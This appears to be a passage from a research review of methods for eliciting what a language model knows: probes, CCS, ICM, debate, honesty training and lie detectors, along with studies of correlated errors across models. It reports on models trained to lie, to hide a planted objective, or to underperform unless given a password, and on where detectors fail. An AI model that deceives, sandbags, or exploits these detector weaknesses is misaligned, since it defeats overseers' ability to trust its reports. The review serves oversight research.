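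Trying every possible set of answers would take too long, so the search begins with about eight questions and random answers. At each step it picks a question, gives it the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other answers, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by s, it keeps the change with probability e^(−s/T), where T is a "temperature" that drops as the search goes on. For example, a change that lowers the score by 1 has a 37% chance of being kept when T is 1 and less than a 1% chance when T is 0.2. Keeping some changes that lower the score early on lets the search escape from a poor set of answers. At the end, the company trains the model on the chosen answers and asks its question.

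ICM selects the truth only if correct answers form a pattern that is already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues designed a test that breaks this condition by always labeling the poem that mentioned the sun as the better of two. No model could have learned this preference beforehand, and ICM did no better than guessing.

A similar failure could hide the altered password function. Suppose the other answers fit the pattern "what a reviewer would report", so the model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 for this function. Answering "No" then adds ln 0.9, or about −0.1, to P(D), while the correct answer adds ln 0.1, or about −2.3.

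The contradiction count does not help here. Wen and colleagues included it to rule out giving every question the same answer, which also makes the answers predictable. In their tests, a contradiction meant that two different answers to one problem were both marked true. But several functions can all be safe, so answering "No" for every function in the program would produce no contradictions. The company could instead ask which of two functions is more likely to contain a weakness, but if nearly all of them are safe, most of those comparisons have no right answer.

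### One objective behind several procedures

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that debate, bootstrapping and ICM all look for answers with high coherence. The paper measures coherence by putting the questions in some order and adding up the log probability the model gives each answer, given the answers before it. ICM uses all the other answers instead. Bootstrapping approximates a method of sampling coherent answers. Two copies of a model that keep revising their arguments in response to each other carry out that method exactly.

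The most coherent set of answers doesn't have to include the most popular answer to each question. In one of their examples, mayonnaise isn't the most common choice for either burgers or fries. But people who choose it for one also choose it for the other, so "mayonnaise for both" is the most probable combination.

Qiu and colleagues do not claim that coherence is the same as truth. They prove a guarantee for a method that balances coherence against accuracy on N labelled questions. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least

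1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

G is about twice the number of bits needed to encode all the correct answers using the pretrained model's predictions. It is small if the model already assigns high probability to the correct answers. With 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is about 70% if the correct answers take 20 bits, but only 10% if they take 200.

The theorem also requires the labelled questions to be a random sample of all the questions. The company can't meet this condition, because a random sample of functions would include some that nobody can label reliably. So the theorem supports these methods where the pretrained model is already a good guide to the truth, but the company can't use the theorem to find out whether the model is a good guide.

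### Learning from labels and examples

An easy-to-hard probe reads the same activations as CCS but learns from questions with known answers. Canavan and colleagues trained theirs on statements about which of two numbers is larger. If p is the probability the probe gives that a statement is true, training minimises −ln p for true statements and −ln(1 − p) for false ones. The company then applies the probe to its question about the password function and gets a score for yes or no.

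The labels settle which side of a probe means "true", and they rule out many false features. For example, a probe that followed political leaning would do badly on comparisons of numbers. But the labels can't rule out a feature that matches the truth on every easy question and differs from it on hard ones, as a reviewer's verdict may.

Weak-to-strong training uses labels that may be wrong. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a method in which a weak supervisor, either a person or a smaller model, labels examples and a more capable model learns from them, in the hope that it will outperform its supervisor. One possible explanation is that the supervisor recognises a simple pattern in some examples, and the stronger model learns to recognise it in others. An extra term in the training loss can encourage the stronger model to rely more on its own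 predictions.

For the company, the supervisors might be engineers who label the functions as well as they can but mark the password function as safe. The method gives the right answer only if the model learns what the engineers were trying to judge without also learning when they make mistakes.

Honesty training tries to change how the model reports what it knows. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained models on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception. In one example, the model is instructed to pose as a car expert and play down serious faults, and it is trained to admit that it has deceptive goals when a user asks. In another, the model has already told a driver that grinding brakes are normal, and it is trained to take back this advice.

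After the training, the company asks its question and reads the reply. It can also show the model its earlier answer and ask whether that answer contains a falsehood. Wang and colleagues ruled out using labels from the tasks they were testing, so the method depends on honesty carrying over from unrelated examples to those tasks. They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, so honesty training does not help if the model has not detected the secret password.

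### Debate

In a debate, one copy of the model argues that the function contains a weakness and another argues that it does not. A human judge reads the exchange and chooses a winner, and training rewards the winner. According to Dung and Mai, this method assumes that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood.

Debate could work for the password function because a judge who would never notice the secret password in a long piece of code could check it if a debater pointed to the right line. But if neither copy recognises the weakness, the judge hears no good argument for yes. The judge may also fail to understand a correct argument, or the copies may collude. Developers can replace the human judge with another model to save money, but the final answer then depends on AI in one more way.

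### The formal account of eliciting latent knowledge

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training can guarantee an honest model. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show how facts in an environment affect one another, what a decision-maker can observe, and what it is rewarded for. A fact is latent for people who can't observe it directly. The weakness in the password function is latent for the company's engineers, so the model's reward can depend on it only through what they believe.

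One paper distinguishes a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest answer, which is the most probable one according to the model's own picture of the world. Suppose a model is asked whether a password function has a vulnerability, and it gives a 70% chance that the function is safe. If the function is in fact vulnerable, "No" is honest but false. The paper proves that, in suitable environments, a model with enough ability and information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so it is reasonable to try to teach honesty by rewarding correct answers.

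The difficulty arises with questions outside the training set. Suppose the company trains its model only on functions that the engineers judge correctly. A model that reports weaknesses and a model that predicts the engineers' answers then give the same outputs in training and earn the same reward. On the password function, the honest model outputs yes if it recognises the weakness, but the predictor, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, outputs no because the engineers would say no.

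Their main theorem is that a training strategy which treats all equally capable models alike may produce the evaluation simulator, even if every evaluation during training was correct. If the engineers make mistakes that the model can learn to predict, predicting their evaluations earns more reward than telling the truth, so any model that maximises its reward becomes an evaluation simulator.

This second result is a problem for weak-to-strong training, because the supervisor is likely to make predictable mistakes. The training can succeed only if the model does not fit the supervisor's labels perfectly, which may be why encouraging a model to trust its own predictions helps.

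The theorem rules out certainty but gives no estimate of how likely an evaluation simulator is. Real training may also favour some models over others that perform equally well, for example because they are simpler to learn. The theorem might also not apply to a strategy that looks inside the model, and Friedl and colleagues recommend research on using activations for feedback. But looking inside does not remove the ambiguity by itself, because Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss can also give the same score to truth and to something else.

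Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same set of facts. A real model might have no concept that matches what the company means by a concealed weakness, and then it would be unclear what counts as an honest answer.

### Dung and Mai's failure modes

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail. The techniques include weak-to-strong training, debate and representation engineering. In representation engineering, as in probing, researchers look for directions in the activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, but they also alter the activations to change the model's behaviour.

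| Condition | Weak-to-strong training | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Not at risk | Unclear | Not at risk |
| AI ability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | At risk | At risk | Not at risk |
| Models learn early to feign good behaviour | At risk | Not at risk | At risk |
| AI systems collude | At risk | At risk | Not at risk |
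| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | At risk | At risk | Not at risk |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | At risk | At risk | Not at risk |
| Safety training generalises in dangerous ways | At risk | At risk | At risk |

Weak-to-strong training and debate share five of these conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only the last one, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining the two. But they are inconsistent about whether that condition threatens representation engineering. They say it does in their table and main analysis, but later say that only feigned good behaviour threatens this method.

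Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It also concerns whether a technique prevents harm, while the company wants to know whether several methods give the same wrong answer. Two techniques can be at risk under the same condition and still fail on different questions. Conversely, some of Knight and Leveson's programs failed together because of faults with no obvious connection. The company can therefore use a list of shared conditions to decide what to test, but not to measure how often the methods fail together.

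### What each method depends on

The next table applies the same idea to the methods in this section. D means a source describes or demonstrates the dependence, I means the dependence is inferred from the method's design, and a dash means the design does not require it. The first column shows whether a method relies on the company's model, rather than a separate one, for the answer.

| Method | Same model | Pretraining data | Reads activations | Labels on easy cases | Truth as the most prominent consistent feature |
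|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | D | D | – | – | D |
| Few-shot questions with labels | D | I | – | D | I |
| Bootstrapped few-shot questions | D | D | – | – | D |
| Consistency checks | I | I | – | – | I |
| CCS | D | D | D | Only to decide which side means "Yes" (D) | D |
| Principal-component probe | D | I | D | Only to decide which side means "Yes" (D) | D |
| ICM | D | D | – | – | D |
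| Easy-to-hard probe | D | I | D | D | D |
| Weak-to-strong training | D | D | – | A supervisor's labels, which may be wrong (D) | I |
| Honesty training | D | I | – | Honest replies on other topics (D) | I |
| Debate | D | D | – | – | I, if there is no judge |

Most of the documented entries in the last column come from Canavan and colleagues, who found that prominent features other than truth misled both prompting methods and probes. They did not test weak-to-strong training but point out that it uses confidence losses similar to those in the unsupervised methods.

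CCS and the principal-component probe are the clearest example of two methods that share a flaw. CCS enforces a rule of logic and the probe looks for variation, but both read the same adjusted activations and can follow the same prominent feature, so their agreement is little better evidence than a single result. Similarly, bootstrapping and ICM search for answers in different ways but use the same pretrained model to determine which answers fit together. Canavan and colleagues cite research in which the two produced labels of similar accuracy.

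An experimenter's choices can also give probes a shared flaw. A model has many layers of activations, and Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS worked best on a set of mathematics problems, then used it for their other probes too. If a different layer had represented truth better on some harder task, all the probes would have missed it.

Weak-to-strong training and an easy-to-hard probe look less alike, since the training changes the model and the probe only reads its activations. But if the same engineers supply the labels for both, both may learn to predict what those engineers would say. This is an inference from the methods' design. The company could test it by planting weaknesses that its engineers usually miss.

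An easy-to-hard probe and CCS differ more usefully, even though they read the same activations. Number comparisons can rule out political leaning as the feature a probe follows, which the CCS loss can't do. But the easy-to-hard probe may have learned something specific to numbers, while CCS learns from the company's own functions. On Schupbach's account, using both is worthwhile because each can rule out a rival explanation that the other does not.

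Judged debate and a probe differ in more of their inputs than most other pairs of methods. The probe uses no judge, so its answer doesn't depend on how persuasive an argument is, and debate doesn't require a prominent direction in the activations. A judge who checks the line of code that accepts the secret password also uses evidence from the code itself, which none of the probes can provide. If debate and a probe gave the same answer, neither a gullible judge nor a misleading direction in the activations would easily explain the agreement.

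Both still depend on the same model, as do all the methods in the table. If pretraining never gave the model what it needs to recognise this kind of weakness, an ideal probe would find no sign of it, neither debater would mention it, and a perfectly honest model would answer no. The company would then be in a position like that of Avery and his colleagues, whose six tests all used one purified sample. To expose the error, the company would need a method that does not get its answer from this model, such as running the function on millions of random passwords. Even that would probably miss a long enough secret password.

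## Experiments on elicitation where the answers are known

Researchers can test elicitation methods on questions whose answers they know but withhold from the methods. Such a test can show how often several methods agree, and how often they are right when they do. Most published experiments report only each method's accuracy separately, but they still reveal several mistakes that different methods share.

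### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues published the earliest of these demonstrations in 2023. They tried to classify film reviews as positive or negative using activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS, a principal-component probe and k-means, which sorts activations into two groups, all did well on the ordinary reviews. Then the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each text. Accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The principal-component probe and k-means now sorted the reviews mostly by the added word. CCS gave mixed results that depended on its random starting values, and many of its 50 probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the word. A probe trained on correct labels still worked, so the activations still contained the information about whether the reviews were positive or negative.

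A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. All three methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment, so they gave largely the same answers and, like Alice, were right only about half the time. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the methods may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, rather than an opinion. A model trained to follow instructions resisted the effect until the text repeated her opinion several times.

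The methods disagreed in a subtler experiment. The prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, then asked about a new text. When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while the other two methods mostly stayed accurate. Someone who didn't know the right answers could have noticed this disagreement, but there was no such disagreement to notice in the experiments with the extra words and the stated opinions.

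### Canavan and colleagues' three challenges

People don't end real questions with "Banana", so Canavan and colleagues looked for similar failures in more ordinary material. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and did not let them reason before answering. They used the larger model for the questions with no right answer, both models for the computer commands, and the smaller model for the rest.

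| Challenge | Material | Task |
|---|---|---|
| A feature more prominent than truth | School maths problems with an added cue | Pick the correct solution from two |
| | Political statements from a fact-checking site | Judge factual correctness or political leaning, as the prompt asks |
| | Comments from a news site | Judge toxicity or sexual explicitness, as the prompt asks |
| Unbalanced training examples | Correct and incorrect maths solutions | Rank correct solutions above incorrect ones |
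| | Safe and malicious computer commands | Rank safe sequences above malicious ones |
| Questions with no right answer | Maths solutions mixed with political opinions | Be confident about the maths but not about the opinions |

In one maths experiment, the prompt included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer lowered accuracy more because it was more prominent in the model.

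The political statements produced a clearer failure. Factual correctness and political leaning were unrelated in this collection, so a method could not do well on one by following the other. Every method correctly followed leaning when the prompt was about leaning, but when it was about factual correctness, all except the ensembles of principal-component probes still matched leaning more closely than correctness.

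An invented example shows how misleading agreement between methods can be. Suppose two methods each match political leaning on 80% of the statements, and their exceptions are independent. They will agree on 68% of the statements, but each will be right about the facts only half the time, even when they agree.

The comments from the news site had a similar problem. When the target was sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as it matched explicitness, or better. Different methods had avoided this problem on the political statements. Without the answers, a researcher could not have known which exception to trust, and a vote among all the methods would probably have favoured the wrong feature both times.

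### Rare weaknesses and unanswerable questions

The company with the suspect program would also face the second challenge, because nearly all of its code is safe. If every solution in the training set is wrong, all the "Yes" texts are false and all the "No" texts are true. CCS and the principal-component probe subtract the average of each group, which should then remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". Yet both methods did about as well on training sets of wrong solutions as on balanced ones, or better, and much worse when every solution was correct. The same argument applies in both cases, so it does not explain the difference.

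Computer commands were closer to the company's problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had written sequences of ten commands for various tasks. The malicious sequences also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

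When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model, although it had learned only from comparisons of numbers, and 0.67 with the smaller model. In their shorter account, Canavan and colleagues attribute the poor results of the unsupervised methods partly to prominent features such as length.

Even the 0.87 may be inflated. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have gained some accuracy by recognising the weaker model's style.

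For the third challenge, a good method should give political opinions middling scores, because they are neither correct nor incorrect. Canavan and colleagues mixed the two sets of scores in equal proportions and measured how much of the total variance came from the maths:

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

The result is 50% if the two sets have the same average and variance, and 91% if the opinions have only a tenth of the variance. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. High confidence therefore did not indicate that a question had a right answer.

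These tests were easier for the probes than real use would be, because the researchers used the known answers to choose the layer of activations. They also used the answers to choose which side of each unsupervised probe meant "true", keeping whichever gave the higher AUROC, so a probe that got every answer backwards would have received a perfect score. The company could not make either choice this way for weaknesses that nobody has found.

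### Why ensembles of probes helped only partly

Canavan and colleagues hoped that truth might be one of the less prominent features, even if it was not the most prominent. They combined 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions in the activations or the leading principal components.

One method combined the probes by consensus. It added them one at a time and compared each with the running total of those before it. A probe got a weight of +1 if it agreed with the total on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise, which reversed its answers. Without this step, probes pointing in opposite directions would have canceled out.

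Consensus can be used to set each probe's direction, but not to identify the one probe that follows the truth. Probes with larger scores count for more, but otherwise all probes count equally. If most of them respond more to political leaning than to truth, their total will too. Heesen and colleagues' voting example has the same weakness when two methods that always make the same guess outvote a perfect one.

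Another way of combining the probes weighted them by their performance on easy questions with known answers. Each probe's weight was proportional to e^((A − 0.5)/0.1), where A is its AUROC on those questions, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counted about 55 times as much as one at 0.5. The weights depend on correctness rather than agreement with other probes, but a probe that does well on comparisons of numbers may still fail on questions about politics.

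Canavan and colleagues also trained a single probe on the CCS loss and easy labels together. Each of these combinations sometimes beat the older methods, but none was reliable. For example, the principal-component ensembles avoided political leaning on the fact-checked statements but not toxicity on the news comments. Rescaling the probes so that their scores varied equally made the results worse in a test on the maths problems with the professor's opinion.

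### Models that Anthropic expected to lie

The Llama experiments tested whether methods could find the truth in a model that had no particular reason to conceal it. Wang and colleagues, at Anthropic, compared methods on models that gave false answers even though there was evidence that they had the right ones. They used five situations:

- A prompt gives the model a role that puts pressure on it to lie, such as a campaign worker talking to a voter.
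- A question implies that the user plans to cause harm, and the model picks the wrong option.
- The model does maths badly unless the prompt contains a password.
- The model obeys an encrypted instruction but denies knowing about it.
- The model pursues a hidden objective and denies having one.

Anthropic had trained models specially for the last three. Wang and colleagues measured how often each method produced honest answers and how well it detected lies in answers already given:

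| Type of method | Honest answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, with no special treatment | 27% | AUROC 0.82 |
| Honesty training | 52% | Small improvement |
| Honesty training with an honesty prompt | 65% | AUROC 0.88 |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | Some improvement | AUROC 0.54 |
| Adding random noise to the activations | Helped only with the password | – |
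| Probes for truth | – | Poor early results, so the researchers stopped |

The 0.82 in the first row is notable because the same model had produced the lies. When Wang and colleagues quoted its answers back to it and asked whether they contained falsehoods, it often identified the ones that did. This conflict between its responses was useful evidence. Agreement would have been reassuring only if training had not also taught the model to defend its lies, and they did not try hard to teach it that.

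Results also varied widely around the averages. The best combination reached about 80% honesty or more in three situations but recovered only 58% of the password-locked model's ability. The best detector for questions that implied harm, which the table leaves out, was a single internal feature that seemed to represent the correct option in a multiple-choice question. It made no mistakes on those questions, but nobody would expect it to work on open questions.

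Even the known answers depended partly on AI, because in three of the situations another Claude model labelled the responses after the researchers told it the relevant facts. Wang and colleagues write that they could not always be confident their labels were correct.

### Different routes to a planted objective

The model with the hidden objective came from a 2025 auditing exercise in which teams tried to find an objective that its trainers had planted. Samuel Marks and colleagues first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it did not belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. It developed a general tendency to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly.

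According to Wang and colleagues, the original researchers found two ways to get around the model's denials. They could write the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue, or have it write as someone other than the assistant, since its training in secrecy applied mainly to the assistant role. Both methods could produce text suggesting that the model knew about its objective.

Wang and colleagues later added honesty training, after which the model honestly answered 36% of questions about its goals, compared with 10% for prompting. When they also used an honesty prompt, one reply listed several planted habits, including the chocolate one. Asking each question four times with an honesty prompt was about as likely to produce at least one honest answer as the best single attempt with honesty training. Probes were poor at detecting this model's lies.

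A majority vote would have given the wrong answer here, because most of the answers were denials and the few confessions were true. An auditor could check a confession by asking the model for recipes and looking for chocolate in them. That check does not rely on what the model says about itself, and neither a vote nor a count of agreeing methods could replace it.

If two methods both turn up chocolate in recipes, the match is unlikely to be chance, so they probably have a common source. That source might be the planted objective or only the model's memory of the documents that described the biases. All the successful methods used text from the same model, so their agreement can't show which explanation is right, but observing the model's behavior can. Wang and colleagues admit they are unsure how well the model understands its own goal.

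### When detectors meet a new kind of lie

Good results on one kind of lie may not carry over to another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. One was a language model that read the reasoning the tested model wrote before its answer, another used the probabilities of the tested model's replies to further questions, and two were probes. They tested the detectors first on models prompted to lie, then on 13 models they had trained to lie.

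In one case, the trained model believed the user was female. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French but denied having any information about the user's gender. The belief was explicit in its written reasoning, so the researchers could confirm that the denial was a lie.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. The detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm the lies. The other three detectors had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies, but scored only 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on the trained models.

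The drop makes agreement among the three detectors much weaker evidence. Suppose each detector is as accurate on lies as on honest answers, and that they fail independently. At 83% accuracy each, a unanimous verdict would have a likelihood ratio of about 116. With their scores on the trained models, the ratio would be only about 2. Someone who calibrated the detectors on prompted lies would therefore greatly overestimate the value of their agreement on trained lies, even if the detectors shared no flaw.

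Cooney and colleagues also raise doubts about earlier tests. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them believed anything different from what they said. A detector that found no lie in such a model might therefore have been right.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify what probes detected instead of truth. It tested eight earlier probes on models playing roles such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. Many probes failed to flag the characters' false statements, especially when the true and false answers were both given in the same role.

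The researchers then built tests in which truth conflicted with one other property at a time:

| Property in conflict with truth | How the test worked |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, so a wrong answer became more probable |
| A character's belief | The model played someone who privately believed that 7 × 6 = 13 |
| Obedience | The prompt asked for square brackets, but only the wrong answer used them |

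Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests, which resemble Campbell and Fiske's check for discriminant validity. The eight probes differed mainly in their training data, so several could agree because they had all learned to recognise obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including correct answers that broke an instruction, and it passed all three tests. But they designed it after learning how the others failed, so it might still fail on a property they did not test.

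### Counting errors on the same questions

None of these accuracy scores can show how often two methods make the same mistake. On questions with two possible answers, a researcher can work this out from one more number, the proportion of questions on which the methods agree. If their accuracies are a and b and they agree on a proportion A of the questions, then

P(both wrong) = (A + 1 − a − b) / 2

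If two methods are each 80% accurate and fail independently, they will agree on 68% of questions and both be wrong on 4%. If they agree on 90% instead, both are wrong on 15%. The chance that a shared answer is wrong rises from about 6% to 17%, although neither method has become less accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues measured this for CCS and the principal-component probe. In every combination of model and dataset they compared, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would have. The formula implies that they also shared more errors.

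A comparison of more different methods gave a more hopeful result. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, asked two small language models questions directly and also trained probes on their activations. They recorded which method was right on each question and how confident it was. They also combined the two by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. These are the accuracies on a set of school science questions:

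| Model | Direct question | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |

When both methods are wrong, their average must be wrong too, so with GPT-J both methods were wrong on at most 9.5% of the questions. The probe was wrong on 11.4%, so the direct answer was right and the probe wrong on at least 1.9%. If the errors had been independent, both methods would have been wrong on only 1.8%, but we can't tell from the accuracies alone how close the true figure was to that.

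Liu and colleagues found that the probe and the model's direct answer often disagreed because one was uncertain, and rarely because both were confident of different answers. On some questions the probe was uncertain while the direct answer was confident and correct, and on others the reverse was true. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) similarly found that a model's activations can contain information about the correct answer even when the model writes a wrong one.

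Combining the methods helped much less on two other sets of questions, and in two of the six comparisons it did not help. The researchers also used correct answers from the same datasets to train the probes, and 500 more from each dataset to set the weights. Both models are far less capable than current ones. The experiment shows that a probe and a direct question can produce different mistakes, but not that they would on the company's program.

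These two comparisons come closest to the measurement the company needs. A brief search found no study that reports the errors of a wider set of methods, such as prompts, probes, honesty training and debate, on the same questions. Canavan and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers could rerun at least their prompts and probes and count the shared errors.

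## Shared errors among released language models

Researchers have measured shared errors much more thoroughly between different language models than between different methods applied to one model. This evidence is only indirectly relevant to the company's five methods, because methods that use the same model could share more or fewer errors than separate models do. It mainly shows what the company would gain by asking models from several developers its question.

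### When two models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that both members of a pair of models had answered wrongly, and counted how often the two wrong answers matched. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matching wrong answers | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
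|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer gave the same wrong answer more often, as did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also did so more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

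Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that also uses the probabilities a model gives to each option. Suppose we draw one answer from each of two models according to those probabilities. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two answers match, averaged over all the questions. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has k options, two independent models would match with probability

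c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

The similarity of the models is the excess agreement as a share of the largest excess possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For example, two independent models that are each 70% accurate on four-option questions would give the same answer to 52% of them. If they give the same answer to 76%, κ is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. The company could measure c_obs on its own question set without knowing any answers, but it needs the models' accuracy to calculate c_exp.

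Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. They found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

Both studies assume that independent models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. But some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would tend to choose the same ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a correction that uses all the other models to estimate, for each question, how often two wrong answers would match even if the two models were independent.

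On a yes-or-no question like the company's, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the company needs to know how often they are wrong together. The company also can't avoid the problem by asking a second model to grade the first one's answer. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and all nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

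### Polling the models

If models' mistakes were mostly unrelated, a large vote should cancel many of them out. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested this with five open models from three families, the largest with 235 billion parameters. They asked each model every question 25 times, which gave 125 votes per question, and tried five ways of choosing an answer:

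- Take the majority answer.
- Take the answer that came with the highest stated confidence.
- Weight each vote by its stated confidence.
- Weight each vote by how popular the model expected its answer to be.
- Take the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the models predicted.

The last rule is meant for cases where an informed minority knows that most people are wrong. Suppose 80% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but people predict on average that 92% will say so. The correct answer, that it isn't, gets 20% of the votes when people expected 8%, so the rule selects it.

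No rule consistently improved on a single answer. The pattern is visible in the results for the largest model alone, with 25 votes per question:

| Questions | Single answer | Majority | Highest confidence | Weighted by confidence | Weighted by expected popularity | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (100) | 69.9% | 69.9% | 68.7% | 71.2% | 66.9% | 72.1% |
| Common sense (100) | 75.6% | 77.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% | 69.0% | 75.3% |
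| Expert exam (35) | 21.4% | 20.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 22.8% | 25.4% |
| Future events (100) | 51.8% | 52.1% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 48.9% | 52.0% |

When one model voted repeatedly, it mostly gave its first answer again. When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, the leading answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. Adding other models did not solve the problem either. In a separate test on mathematics problems, when several models got a problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

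The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from voting, because with 100 questions the margin of error on each percentage is about nine points either way. The forecasting questions concerned events after the models' training, so scores near 50% may mean only that the models had no useful information. In that case, a vote could not have helped even if their errors were independent. The makers of the expert exam had rejected questions that leading models could answer, which partly explains why scores on it were far below guessing.

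A smaller model's results on the common-sense questions are also odd. Its single answers were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority vote only 38.9%. This is possible only if the votes were fairly evenly split on many questions the majority got wrong, yet the leading answers on this set hardly ever changed with temperature. A scoring problem may have contributed.

Voting did better in a larger and more recent test. In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority often outvoted a correct answer.

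Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help because the models fail together. The average model scored only 0.746. Someone who did not know which model was best would have done much better by voting than by picking one at random, as in Heesen and colleagues' example of the voter and the purist. Manrique and colleagues needed questions with known answers to find the best model.

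All 15 models missed five of the questions, and some of these failures came from the questions. One was about a government resolution that the prompt did not include. On two others, the correct choice was "both" or "none of the above", and the models chose a concrete option instead. Adding models from more developers would probably not have fixed these mistakes, but supplying the missing document might have fixed the first.

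### Agreement when there is no right answer

When two models give the same answer to a real question, it is hard to tell shared knowledge from shared habits. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ruled out shared knowledge by using questions that had no correct answer. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each to the models, and told them to choose A, B, C or D.

Some pairs of models still agreed more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. If two models each chose every letter a quarter of the time, a kappa of 0.35 would mean that they matched on 51% of the strings instead of 25%. Kappa corrects for each model's overall preference for certain letters, so something in the strings must have led both models to the same choice. They might, for example, have favoured a letter that appeared in the string, though the experiment did not test this.

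Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to similar tendencies that the models acquired in training, and they rule out shared factual knowledge as the only source of correlated answers. The experiment doesn't measure how much these tendencies matter on real questions, where a model usually has better grounds for choosing an answer. But it's a useful control because the models can't be agreeing by getting the answer right. The company could run a similar test by applying its five methods to meaningless text. If the methods agreed there too, their agreement about the program would be weaker evidence.

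### How many independent sources?

A standard formula converts correlated sources into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose n models each estimate some quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

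The average of m independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If r is 0, the n models count as n sources, and if r is 1, they count as one. For any r above 0, m cannot exceed 1/r, however many models are added. A flaw shared by several methods similarly limits how much their agreement can support a result.

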